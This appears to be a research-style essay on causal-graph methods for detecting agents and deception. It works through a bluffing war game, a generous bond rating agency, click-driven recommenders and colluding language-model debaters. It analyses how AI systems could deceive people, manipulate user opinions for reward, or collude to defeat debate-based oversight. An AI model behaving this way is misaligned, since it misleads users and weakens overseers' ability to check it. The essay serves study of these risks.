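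Describing the actor and critic as one agent can fail if the critic has never learned the value of some moves. If the critic wrongly gave defending when weak a score of 0, the actor would retreat when weak, and the critic would never get the feedback needed to correct that score. The two components would then never bluff, even though a single agent pursuing the reward would.

A theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues limits when an analyst can find a deceiver by combining parts. If none of the parts behind a combined decision changes its rule in response to anything, the combined decision can't respond either. The theorem assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information about what the decision depends on, and that each setting of the simpler model's mechanisms results from some intervention on the detailed model. Under these conditions, a frozen actor and a frozen critic can't combine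 into an agent that adapts, so by the adaptation test they can't form a deceiver.

### When a group of language models acts as one

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be an agent. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act, so talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Others hold that a corporation is an agent in its own right. Jørgensen and colleagues take no side and ask only whether treating the group as a rational agent predicts what it does.

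Jørgensen and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated voters. A total of 1,000 citizens live in five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. The citizens have different preferences, which the researchers alter, for example to represent a tax. The researchers then try to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with its own preferences. Their baseline is the level of pollution before any preferences changed.

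| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise citizens' total utility, with payments that make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Take the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Let a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first result is partly true by construction, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives the country a utility of the form the model assumes. The median vote is more informative because it doesn't guarantee that form, and the one-agent model still removes 89% of the baseline's error. Under a random dictator, the model does worse than the baseline. The citizens are the same in all three cases, so whether a country behaves like one agent depends on how it combines their wishes.

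Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the framework to groups of language models, but report no experiments that do this. It could be applied to debate, a proposed safety method in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. The method relies on the debaters being opponents. If they colluded, they would in effect be one agent pursuing something other than the truth.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests when a group of language models acts as an integrated unit. Getting the models to reason about one another's minds moved the groups from disordered behaviour to stable behaviour with aligned goals. The results come from a single task. They also concern how the members' contributions fit together, so they don't show whether the group would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues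 that interactions between simple agents, humans and their environment can give the whole system a kind of agency, but it is a position paper and offers this as a case for further research.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats copies of a single base agent as the extreme case of a group with coordinated goals. The number of agents Algorithm 2 finds in such a group depends on how the modeller records those goals. Suppose a company runs ten copies of a language model to sell its products, and each copy can adapt to what it reads. If all ten respond to one variable for total sales, terminal edges connect them and the algorithm finds one agent. If each copy responds only to its own sales, the algorithm finds ten agents, even though the copies have identical weights.

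The single agent in the first case can still deceive a customer, because a path runs from a copy's message through the customer's purchase to total sales. But if one copy gives another a false report to increase total sales, the algorithm can't record this as deception, just as it couldn't with the human's choice of button. The sufficient-recall repair would separate the two copies if the first had relevant information that the second could only infer from the report. Copies that read exactly the same text would remain one agent, so the division into agents would depend on the copies' information, regardless of shared weights.

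In a debate, the colouring can treat two opponents as one agent. Suppose the model contains one variable for the judge's verdict, which one debater wants to be "yes" and the other "no". Both debaters adapt to how the judge reaches verdicts, and both care about the verdict for its own sake. The verdict's mechanism therefore has terminal edges to both debaters' rules, which puts them in the same group. Giving each debater its own payoff variable downstream of the verdict separates them. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a utility as a function of the variables instead of a variable in the graph, so two agents can want opposite things from the same variable.

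Copies also make the experiments harder to define. Leave-one-out discovery has to change one copy's rule while holding the others fixed. If the rule is the model's weights and all the copies share them, retraining one copy retrains them all. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that can take their values independently, but ten mechanisms that share one set of weights can't vary independently. The experimenter can treat all ten copies' replies as one decision, but this assumes from the start that there is only one agent. The experimenter can instead define each copy's rule as the way it responds to messages given its own standing instructions, and change that rule for one copy at a time.

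## Influence that runs through policies instead of actions

Suppose a shop sells sealed boxes, which it can fill with good or shoddy products at the same cost. A sale earns the shop 1. The customer gains 1 from a good box, loses 1 on a shoddy one and gets nothing by walking away. Customers can't see inside a box before they pay, so packing a good one can't cause its sale. But if customers know how the shop usually packs, a policy of packing good boxes brings in sales that a policy of packing shoddy ones wouldn't.

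Kenton and colleagues describe a game with this structure. One agent makes decision *A*, which affects only the other agent's utility, *U_B*. The other agent makes decision *B*, which affects *U_A*. It must affect *U_B* as well, because otherwise the second agent would have no reason to respond to *A*. No path runs from *A* to *U_A*, but the first agent's policy still affects *U_A* by the route

*Ã* → *B̃* → *B* → *U_A*.

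The shop's packing policy changes the customers' buying policy, which changes what they buy and so what the shop earns. A game graph has no mechanisms, so it doesn't show this route.

The algorithms fail on this game. Leave-one-out discovery holds the customer's policy fixed while it changes what the shop earns money for. With that policy fixed, the shop earns the same whatever it packs, so it has no reason to change its own policy and no arrow runs into *Ã*. Algorithm 2 therefore labels both the shop's decision and its earnings as chance variables. It still finds the customer, who adapts to the shop's policy as the mouse adapts to the ice.

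Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is accurate here and only the game graph is wrong. Their first assumption excludes the game, and their second and third exclude agents that plan around the route through *B̃*. An experiment that leaves both rules free could still detect such an agent. For example, if the experimenter paid the shop for every customer who walked away and let customers learn how it packs, a shop that planned for their reaction would switch to shoddy goods.

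### A rating agency with its fee already paid

The same structure can hide a deceiver. Suppose a bond is sound with probability 0.7. A rating agency sees its quality and publishes a rating. An investor who sees only the rating gains 1 by buying a sound bond and loses 1 by buying a weak one. The bond's issuer, who wants only to sell it, has chosen the agency and paid the fee in advance. The issuer uses an honest rival unless this agency's ratings would lead to more bond sales.

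If the agency is honest, the investor buys 70% of the bonds, no more than with the rival, so the issuer doesn't hire the agency. If the agency calls every bond sound, the investor still buys them all, because the expected gain is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the issuer hires the agency. The investor then falsely believes that each weak bond is sound.

By the formal definition, the agency does not deceive the investor. Its fee doesn't depend on what happens to this bond, so no path runs from the rating through the investor's purchase to the fee, and therefore the agency can't intend the purchase. The algorithms also fail to identify the agency as an agent, for the same reason they fail to identify the shop as one.

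The analysis identifies the issuer, not the agency, as the deceiver. The issuer's choice of agency affects the rating, which affects whether the investor buys and therefore the issuer's payoff. The issuer intends the investor to buy when the bond is weak, because if the investor were certain to buy weak bonds anyway, an honest agency would serve the issuer as well as a generous one. The issuer also doesn't act as though it knew the bond was sound, since it would then have no use for a generous agency. The analysis thus treats the agency as the issuer's tool, although the agency may have become generous in order to get hired. If investors did the hiring, the agency would do better to be honest, because an honest agency is worth 0.7 to an investor and a generous one 0.4.

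A modeller can sometimes bring the agency's motive into the game graph by adding earlier or later events. To represent reputation, the modeller can add a second round in which the issuer sees how many bonds sold and decides whether to hire the agency again. A path then runs from the first round's rating through that round's purchase to the second round's fee. To represent commitment, the modeller can add a decision to sign a binding rating formula. Neither addition is available when other people predict the agency's policy directly, with no earlier act to observe.

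### Agents that choose a rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) analyses such predictions with a well-known thought experiment. A person faces two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected the person to take only that box when they saw it was full, and is empty otherwise. Anyone who sees the million can gain another $1,000 by taking both boxes, but people who reason this way usually find the second box empty and can expect about $11,000. Someone bound in advance to take only the full box could expect $990,010.

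The two ways of choosing correspond to different interventions in a mechanised graph. An agent that chooses an action maximises E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), observations], while one that chooses a rule maximises E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)], without conditioning on what it has seen. The rating agency that has its fee and is looking at a weak bond is like the person looking at the million. Lying about this bond gains it nothing, but it got the fee because its rule is to lie about weak bonds. It is therefore indifferent between the two ratings if it chooses actions, but prefers to call every bond sound if it chooses rules.

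This may matter in practice for AI systems because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, other agents can copy or inspect their code and weights. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to exploit the influence of their own rules, but this probably depends on how the agents are trained. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that a change to the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. A rating algorithm trained on one bond at a time might never learn that generous ratings bring in more fees, but one that engineers selected for its total fees over a year could well do so.

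### A recommender with a model of its user

Such influence can also pass through mechanisms other than another agent's rule, such as the rule that computes a reward. For example, if designers reward the content recommender mentioned earlier for clicks, it may learn to change users' opinions so that they click more.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this danger using the concept of an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if its utility would change when its decision affected only that variable. They prove that a graph with one decision allows the incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. A recommender rewarded for real clicks has such a path, from the posts (*D*) through the user's influenced opinions (*H*₂) to the clicks.

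Rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks, *U*, removes this path. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the recommender would then treat any change in opinion as irrelevant to its performance.

Whether this is right depends on where the model came from. Suppose each user sees two posts. Each post is either news or a rumour, and all the rumours are about the same false story. Users click on news with probability 0.5. They click on a first rumour with probability 0.4, but it convinces them, so they click on a second with probability 0.8. A recommender rewarded for real clicks does best by showing two rumours, which bring in 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 clicks on average, against 1.0 for two news posts.

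Engineers now switch to predicted clicks. If they fit a simple model to the records of past users who saw two rumours, it predicts the average, 0.6, for any rumour. If they instead fit it to data collected by showing each user a single post, it predicts 0.4 for a rumour. The prediction for news is 0.5 either way.

| Data behind the user model | Do rumours convince people? | Predicted clicks per rumour | What the recommender shows |
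|---|---|---|---|
| Past users who saw two posts | Yes | 0.6 | Rumours |
| Past users who saw two posts | No | 0.4 | News |
| Users who saw one post | Yes | 0.4 | News |
| Users who saw one post | No | 0.4 | News |

The first two rows show the path *H̃*₂ → *Ũ* → *D̃* that Kenton and colleagues draw. It runs from the way opinions react to posts, through the reward rule, to the policy. The path disappears when the data come from single posts. The game graph is the same in all four rows.

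Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict whether the *original* user would click, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts, and suggest training it on posts offered individually. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which makes an earlier version of the argument, proposed showing only one post to each user. Everitt and colleagues' verdict holds under that condition, but the graph does not show the condition. Kenton and colleagues note that fitting such models to past user data is common.

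There is also evidence that models of this kind learn how opinions change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a user model on past interactions so that it implicitly learns how users' preferences change. In simulations, the model was effective at estimating how users would respond to new recommenders. They use these estimates to penalise unwanted shifts, but a recommender whose reward came from such a model could exploit the same information.

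### What freezing the user's opinions achieves

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a procedure under which the safe reading holds. It treats the frozen user model as a path-specific objective, the method that kept S from learning to bluff in the war game. The designers choose a part of the world that the agent should not use to achieve its goals, and score each action as if it had no effect on that part.

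In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. The frozen user model works similarly, because the designers calculate the reward as if the user still held their original opinions.

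Even without an incentive to influence users' opinions, a recommender can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues simulated recommenders with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, as it did even with random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method makes an agent safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove.

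### When to trust incentive analysis on a game graph

Kenton and colleagues trust incentive analysis on a game graph only if every mechanism with incoming arrows belongs to a decision. They consider this condition reasonable in many cases, but a recommender whose reward depends on past users' behaviour violates it.

The condition is stricter than necessary, because only arrows on a path to some agent's decision rule matter. If engineers refit a click model every night but nobody uses its predictions to reward or train the recommender, the arrow into the click model's mechanism is harmless.

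The condition is too weak in another respect. It holds in the bond example, because the only mechanisms that respond to anything are the decision rules of the issuer and the investor, yet the analysis misses the agency's motive. The analyst must also assume that agents take one another's rules as given. When this assumption fails in the bond example, a hand-drawn game graph at least shows a clue, because there is no path from the agency to its own utility. The recommender's graph has no such clue, so the analyst has to ask the engineers whether the reward function would have been different if users had reacted differently to what they saw.

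### Is the user a target?

In the recommender's game graph, the user's opinions are chance variables, so the user can't be a target of deception until the modeller adds a decision for them, such as whether to forward the false story to friends. Even then, no path runs from that decision to the predicted clicks, so the recommender can't intend it and the user is still not formally a target.

A recommender rewarded for clicks predicted by a model fitted to past users does not intend the user's false belief, but this offers little reassurance. It shows the same two rumours as a recommender rewarded for real clicks, and the user ends up with the same false belief. The recommender rewarded for real clicks does intend the belief, because if the user were certain to believe the story by the second post anyway, it would show news first and then a rumour, for 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 clicks. That certainty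 makes no difference to the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, because its reward for a rumour is 0.6 whatever this user believes.

Carey and colleagues anticipated this kind of gap. They write that the absence of an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a "proxy" for it. Here, predicted clicks are a proxy for persuasion.

Kenton and colleagues go further and interpret the path from *H̃*₂ to *D̃* as a sign that the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way, but the path alone doesn't establish this. If everyone believed the false story whatever they saw, and the engineers refitted the model, its prediction for rumours would rise to 0.8 and the recommender would still show them. So by the behavioural test of intention, the recommender does not spread rumours in order to be believed. It responds to persuasion because convinced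 users click more.

The case for a goal is stronger if the engineers keep refitting the model to data that the recommender's own posts generate. The policy then affects the reward rule, which adds an arrow from *D̃* to *Ũ*. A recommender that starts with rumours keeps producing data from which the model predicts 0.6, so it keeps showing rumours. One that starts with news, and only occasionally shows a rumour at random, keeps getting predictions of about 0.4 and stays with news. But if the engineers compared whole policies over many refits and kept the one with the most predicted clicks, they would choose rumours, which get 1.2 predicted clicks against 1.0 for news. Persuasion would then benefit the recommender through its policy, as generosity benefits the rating agency.

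### Extending the analysis to dependent mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised graphs could support a form of incentive analysis that allows for dependent mechanisms, but leave this to future work. MacDermott and colleagues also expect mechanised graphs to make it possible to analyse agents that choose rules, but they don't carry out that analysis.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) addresses the related problem of designing interventions that break or preserve dependencies between policies. In its example, the job market of Hammond and colleagues, making university attendance independent of how hard-working people are removes the firm's reason to consider the workers' policy. The paper also defines "incentive invariance" as a property of interventions that leave the pattern of dependencies between mechanisms unchanged. A regulator could break a similar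 dependency in the bond market by assigning rating agencies at random. The issuer could then no longer respond to how an agency rates, so agencies would not gain business by rating generously.

This helps a designer who already knows which dependency to remove, but it doesn't identify which variables an agent has an incentive to control. Everitt and colleagues' path criterion identifies those variables from an ordinary game graph, but a similar criterion for dependent mechanisms still seems to be missing. One could look for paths in the mechanised graph that start from an agent's decision rule instead of its decision. For the rating agency, this would find a path from its rule to the issuer's rule, then to the issuer's choice and the fee. That path explains why the agency benefits from being generous, but it bypasses the investor's purchase, so it wouldn't identify the investor as the target.

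## How the choice of variables changes the agents found

In every case so far, a modeller chose the variables before testing began. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance" make sense only relative to that choice. If the model leaves out a utility, the algorithms may label one of its causes a utility instead, and if it leaves out a decision, they may label one of its effects a decision.

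### One thermometer, three models

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer whose blueprint (*B*) affects what kind of thermometer gets built (*T*), which affects whether its reading is correct (*C*). Suppose the blueprint specifies Celsius or Fahrenheit markings, and a workshop follows it 95% of the time. A reading is correct if the markings match the scale people use locally, which is Celsius at first.

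| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the first model, a designer who learns that people have switched to Fahrenheit will draw a Fahrenheit blueprint, so there is a terminal edge *C̃* → *B̃*. The designer would also adapt if the workshop started reading drawings by the opposite convention, but only because the markings affect correctness, so the edge *T̃* → *B̃* is not terminal.

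The second model leaves out the blueprint. When people switch to Fahrenheit, the share of new thermometers with Celsius markings falls from 95% to 5%. An edge now runs from *C̃* to *T̃*, and it is terminal because nobody would have changed the thermometers if their markings did not affect correctness.

The two models seem to disagree about whether *T̃* responds to *C̃*, but *T̃* stands for a different thing in each. In the first model it is the workshop's rule for turning a blueprint into a thermometer, P(*T* | *B*), which is the same before and after the switch. In the second it is the overall distribution of thermometers,

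P(*T*) = Σ_b P(*T* | *B* = *b*) P(*B* = *b*),

which includes the designer's rule as well as the workshop's. For Celsius thermometers this is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 before the switch and 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 after it. An intervention on *T̃* also means something different. In the first model it changes how the workshop reads drawings, and the designer can compensate. In the second it fixes which thermometers come out, whatever the designer does.

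The third model leaves out correctness, so the thermometer has no children in the graph. The experimenter therefore has nothing to cut in step 4 of Algorithm 1, and the designer's response to the workshop counts as terminal. The same thing happened to the mouse's position in the model without the cheese. Kenton and colleagues think all three answers are reasonable, because we can say that someone decided on a blueprint to get the right thermometer, or decided on a thermometer to get correct readings.

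### The war game without the signaller's payoff

Leaving out a variable does more damage when there are two agents. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* considers a model of the war game that omits S's payoff, *U_S*, but the algorithms can be worked through by hand. S still wants the same things, but because *U_S* is missing from the model, the experimenter can't measure it, change it or cut it off from anything.

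Four variables remain: S's type *X*, the moves *D_S* and *D_T*, and T's payoff *U_T*. Leave-one-out discovery finds the same mechanism edges as before, apart from the one that started at *Ũ_S*. The two terminal tests then give these results:

| Edge | Step 4: cut the first variable off from its children | Step 5: cut the second variable off from its children | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ũ_T* → *D̃_T* | Nothing to cut, response survives | Response vanishes | Yes |
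| *D̃_T* → *D̃_S* | Response survives | Response vanishes | Yes |
| *X̃* → *D̃_T* | Response vanishes | Response vanishes | No |
| *D̃_S* → *D̃_T* | Response vanishes | Response vanishes | No |

Only the second row has changed. As before, a weak S switches to retreating if T never attacks. In the full model, the experimenter can stop this response by making S's payoff independent of attacks. Here, the only child of T's move is T's own payoff. Cutting that link doesn't affect S, which still dislikes being attacked, so the edge passes step 4.

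In step 5 the experimenter makes T's move independent of S's, then varies T's rule while keeping that independence, for example from "always attack" to "never attack". S can no longer influence T, so under either rule S does what its type prefers. S therefore no longer responds to the change in T's rule, and the edge keeps its terminal label.

Algorithm 2 now assigns labels based on the terminal edges. Terminal edges run into *D̃_S* and *D̃_T*, so both moves are decisions. Terminal edges run out of *Ũ_T* and *D̃_T*, so T's payoff and T's move are both utilities. The edges form a single chain, *Ũ_T* → *D̃_T* → *D̃_S*, so all three variables get the same colour. The algorithm has merged the deceiver and the target into one agent, which leaves no separate target for S to deceive.

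S's missing payoff depended on S's type, S's move and T's move, but only T's move gets the payoff's label. S's type doesn't get it because S can't affect its type, and so has no reason to adapt to how common each type is. S's move doesn't get it because S's preference for one move over the other would have to appear as an arrow from *D̃_S* to itself, which the formalism forbids.

S still has a motive for deception if someone separates the players by hand. Suppose S gets a payoff of 2 when T does not attack and 0 otherwise. Against a T that attacks only those who retreat, S earns 2.0 by always defending and 1.8 by being honest. Honesty would also earn 2.0 if T were guaranteed not to attack a weak S, but it would still earn 1.8 if the guarantee covered only a strong S. S therefore intends T not to attack when S is weak, as in the full game, and the other conditions for deception still hold.

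### Which payoff is missing makes a difference

Forgetting T's payoff instead has a different effect. T still adapts when weak players become common, but the only child of its move is now S's payoff. Cutting that link does not stop T's response, because T's real reason is outside the model. The response therefore fails step 5, T's move becomes a chance variable, and the game has no target. The same procedure gives the result when both payoffs are missing:

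| Payoffs in the model | Decisions | Utilities | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| S's and T's | Both moves | Both payoffs | S and T |
| Only T's | Both moves | T's move, T's payoff | One, made of S and T |
| Only S's | S's move | S's payoff | S |
| Neither | S's move | T's move | S |

Two signs can warn the modeller that something is missing. The first appears when the model includes only T's payoff. T's move is then labelled both a decision and a utility, which a causal game doesn't allow. Under the five assumptions of Kenton and colleagues, terminal edges run only from utilities to decisions and no such overlap can occur, so an overlap means that at least one assumption has failed.

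The last two rows show no overlap, but in both, T's rule responds to other mechanisms although it has no incoming terminal edge. T could be something like the refitted click model, or it could be an agent whose goal the modeller has left out. This pattern isn't enough to distinguish the two, but the experimenter can use it to decide where to look for another variable.

Another check is whether the merged agent would behave as S and T do. It would maximise T's payoff plus some value *w* for not attacking. In the usual equilibrium, S always defends and T never attacks, so this total is 0.9 + *w*. If S were honest instead, T would attack every weak player and no strong one, and the total would be 1 + 0.9*w*. The merged agent would therefore bluff only if *w* is at least 1.

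If S's rule is fixed at "always defend" and the share of strong players is lowered to 40%, the real T attacks. A merged agent would get 0.6 from attacking and 0.4 + *w* from holding off, so it would attack only if *w* is at most 0.2. No value of *w* fits both results. The merged model is therefore not a valid abstraction by the test of Jørgensen and colleagues, unlike the one-agent model of the actor and critic.

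### Does agency survive a coarser description?

In a comment on the forum post he wrote with colleagues, Kenton conjectured that using fewer variables can change the number of agents but not whether there are any. The models above fit this conjecture, since every version of the thermometer and of the war game contains at least one agent. Kenton also expected that using fewer variables would affect which ones count as decisions or utilities. But the paper allows that a coarser choice of variables may affect whether agents are discovered at all.

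A small change to the war game shows that the conjecture needs a restriction. In the changed game, S is replaced by an automatic flag that goes up for strong players and down for weak ones. If the model includes T's payoff, T is the only agent. If the payoff is left out, T's move has no children, its response to the share of strong players fails step 5, and the method finds no agents, even though T has not changed and still adapts to everything it did before.

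Ruling out such cases requires the coarser model to keep something that each agent's decision affects and that the agent cares about, either directly or as a step towards a goal. Kenton and colleagues list this among the conditions for finding a decision. With that restriction, the conjecture is plausible for a single agent, but nobody seems to have proved it. The conjecture would also be little help to someone investigating deception, who needs to know that there are two agents, not just at least one.

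### How far the modelling advice helps

Kenton and colleagues give some advice on choosing variables:

- Each variable should represent something that matters, either because an agent could use it to influence the world or because it is valuable in itself.
- It should be clear how to measure and how to change each variable, including each mechanism.
- A variable's values should cover every possible outcome, and no two of them should be able to occur together.
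- Variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another by definition.

The last three rule out badly formed models. A variable for the mouse's position with only the values "left" and "middle" would leave out the right-hand square. A model with separate variables for the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit would break logical independence, because nobody could change one while holding the other fixed. Leave-one-out discovery requires being able to do this.

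All three thermometer models follow this advice, so it doesn't help a modeller choose between them. It might even lead a modeller into the mistake in the war game. T's move is easy to observe and override, but how much S minds being attacked isn't recorded anywhere. A modeller who insists on variables with a clear procedure for measuring and changing them could reasonably drop S's payoff. Following the first piece of advice would restore it, but only if the modeller already suspects that S has something to gain. MacDermott and colleagues note that the 2022 algorithm, unlike their own measure, assumes that some variables in the model represent the agents' utilities.

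Jørgensen and colleagues define a utility as a function of the other variables, so they don't need payoff variables. In the war game, S's payoff is a function of its type and the two moves, so the modeller can leave out both payoff variables and still treat S and T as separate agents.

The drawback is that someone has to propose the utility function, and a bad proposal can make anything an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable is a perfectly rational agent if its utility is constant, since every rule is then equally good. They also require a "non-trivial" agent to change its behaviour in response to other mechanisms. But a click model that engineers refit meets the literal requirement too, even with a constant utility.

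The modeller also has to label the mechanisms by hand, and MacDermott and colleagues show that this choice can decide the result. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions. In the mouse example, the modeller could add two ordinary variables, "where the cheese usually is" and "what the mouse has learned", with an arrow from the first to the second and another from the second to the mouse's heading. The mouse's adaptation is then an ordinary chain of causes. The mechanism behind "what the mouse has learned" is the way mice learn, which stays the same when someone moves the cheese, so the method finds no agent.

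### The argument that agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), which shares a co-author, Jonathan Richens, with *Discovering Agents*, argues that this kind of dependence affects every account of agency. It starts from a common view in biology and philosophy that a system has agency if it meets four conditions. It then argues that checking any of the four requires first making a commitment that the system itself does not determine.

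- *The system is an individual, separate from its surroundings.* This requires a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers.
- *The system is the source of its own actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not start its own fall. To draw this distinction in a causal model, one has to choose the variables. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues.
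- *The system has a goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. One needs a principle for deciding which of these goals are meaningful.
- *The system adapts its behaviour to its goal.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but it always gives the same output for the same input. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour one counts.

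Abel and colleagues call these four commitments together a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They present the argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to future work.

Their claim about the source of action is that two plausible sets of variables can give different answers about whether a system contains an agent. The thermometer doesn't support this, because all three models contain an agent. The claim also conflicts with Kenton's conjecture. The game with the automatic flag is a better example, since T is an agent in one model and not in the other, although the second model also shows a sign that something is missing.

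Abel and colleagues go further when they describe the choice of frame as "arbitrary". Having to choose a frame doesn't imply that every choice is equally good. The merged model of S and T predicts when they bluff and attack, and an experiment can show that those predictions are wrong. The thermometer case is different because a formula converts the mechanisms of the first model into those of the second, much as a physicist converts speeds measured from a train into speeds measured from the platform. Models related in this way describe the same facts.

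### The objection that this makes agency a matter of perspective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not an objective feature of anything.

Kagan and colleagues propose instead to sort systems into three classes by how they process information. A system in the first class has no memory and passes its input on in essentially the same form. A system in the second class always transforms its input by the same rule, though it may remember past inputs. In the third class, the rule changes because of what the system has done before. They argue that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them are.

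Like the adaptation test, this excludes a frozen policy, whose rule never changes. It is weaker in that the reason for a rule's change doesn't matter. A click model together with the software that refits it would qualify for the third class.

The classes probably don't escape the problem of frames, because identifying a system's input, memory and output requires knowing where the system ends. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are fuzzy, especially for systems nested inside other systems. They put the classical on/off thermostat in the first class and the "bang-bang" thermostat in the second, although engineers commonly use both names for a device that switches the heating fully on or fully off. The difference may be that some of these devices store whether they are already on. If so, the class depends on whether one counts the switch as part of the thermostat or part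 of the heater.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a position between the two. It defines agents relative to several explicit choices, including what counts as outside the system and over what period to measure the difference the system's actions make. The paper denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of specifying what is being studied. It compares systems only under matching choices. By the same rule, claiming from the adaptation test that one chatbot is an agent and another isn't would have little value unless the experimenter tested both with the same kinds of variables.

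### Blaming a deceiver

If agency depends on a frame, the claim that S deceived T is incomplete until someone specifies the model's variables. This seems to give S an excuse. For example, a company accused of deceiving its customers could present a model that leaves out its profits, and in that model the company and its customers would form a single agent.

We can accept that agency depends on the frame and still reject the model that merges S and T. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but suggest one might build on Dennett's intentional stance and choose frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard the model with two agents is better, because the merged model can't explain both when S bluffs and when T attacks.

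However, a model that predicts correctly may not show whom to blame. Suppose a batch of fridge thermometers reads two degrees too low, so shops with warm fridges pass their inspections. A model without the blueprint correctly shows that somebody made the thermometers this way because of the effect on inspections. It can't show whether this was the designer or the workshop, since *T̃* combines their two rules. The first model can, so it is preferable when an inspector might want to hold one of them responsible, even if both models predict the same thermometers.

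On Kagan and colleagues' view, whether S is an agent is a fact about S, so a model that omits its payoff is mistaken. In principle, this stops anyone from denying that S is an agent by leaving out its payoff, but the investigator still has to find the right variables. Kagan and colleagues also warn that inferring agency from behaviour alone can lead people to attribute responsibility to the wrong things. Since their condition is only a necessary one, it could rule out agency but not establish it. A frozen S that bluffs would fail the condition, and the investigator would turn to the engineers who trained it.

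Everitt drew a similar distinction in the forum discussion when Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so Everitt regards it as reflecting a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He contrasted these with "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt without being redesigned, but said his thoughts on this were only half developed. Inherited agency does not always come from someone who can be blamed. The engineers can be held responsible for a frozen S, but when a moth's eye-like wing spots frighten off birds, the process that adapted was evolution, which nobody holds responsible for the deception.
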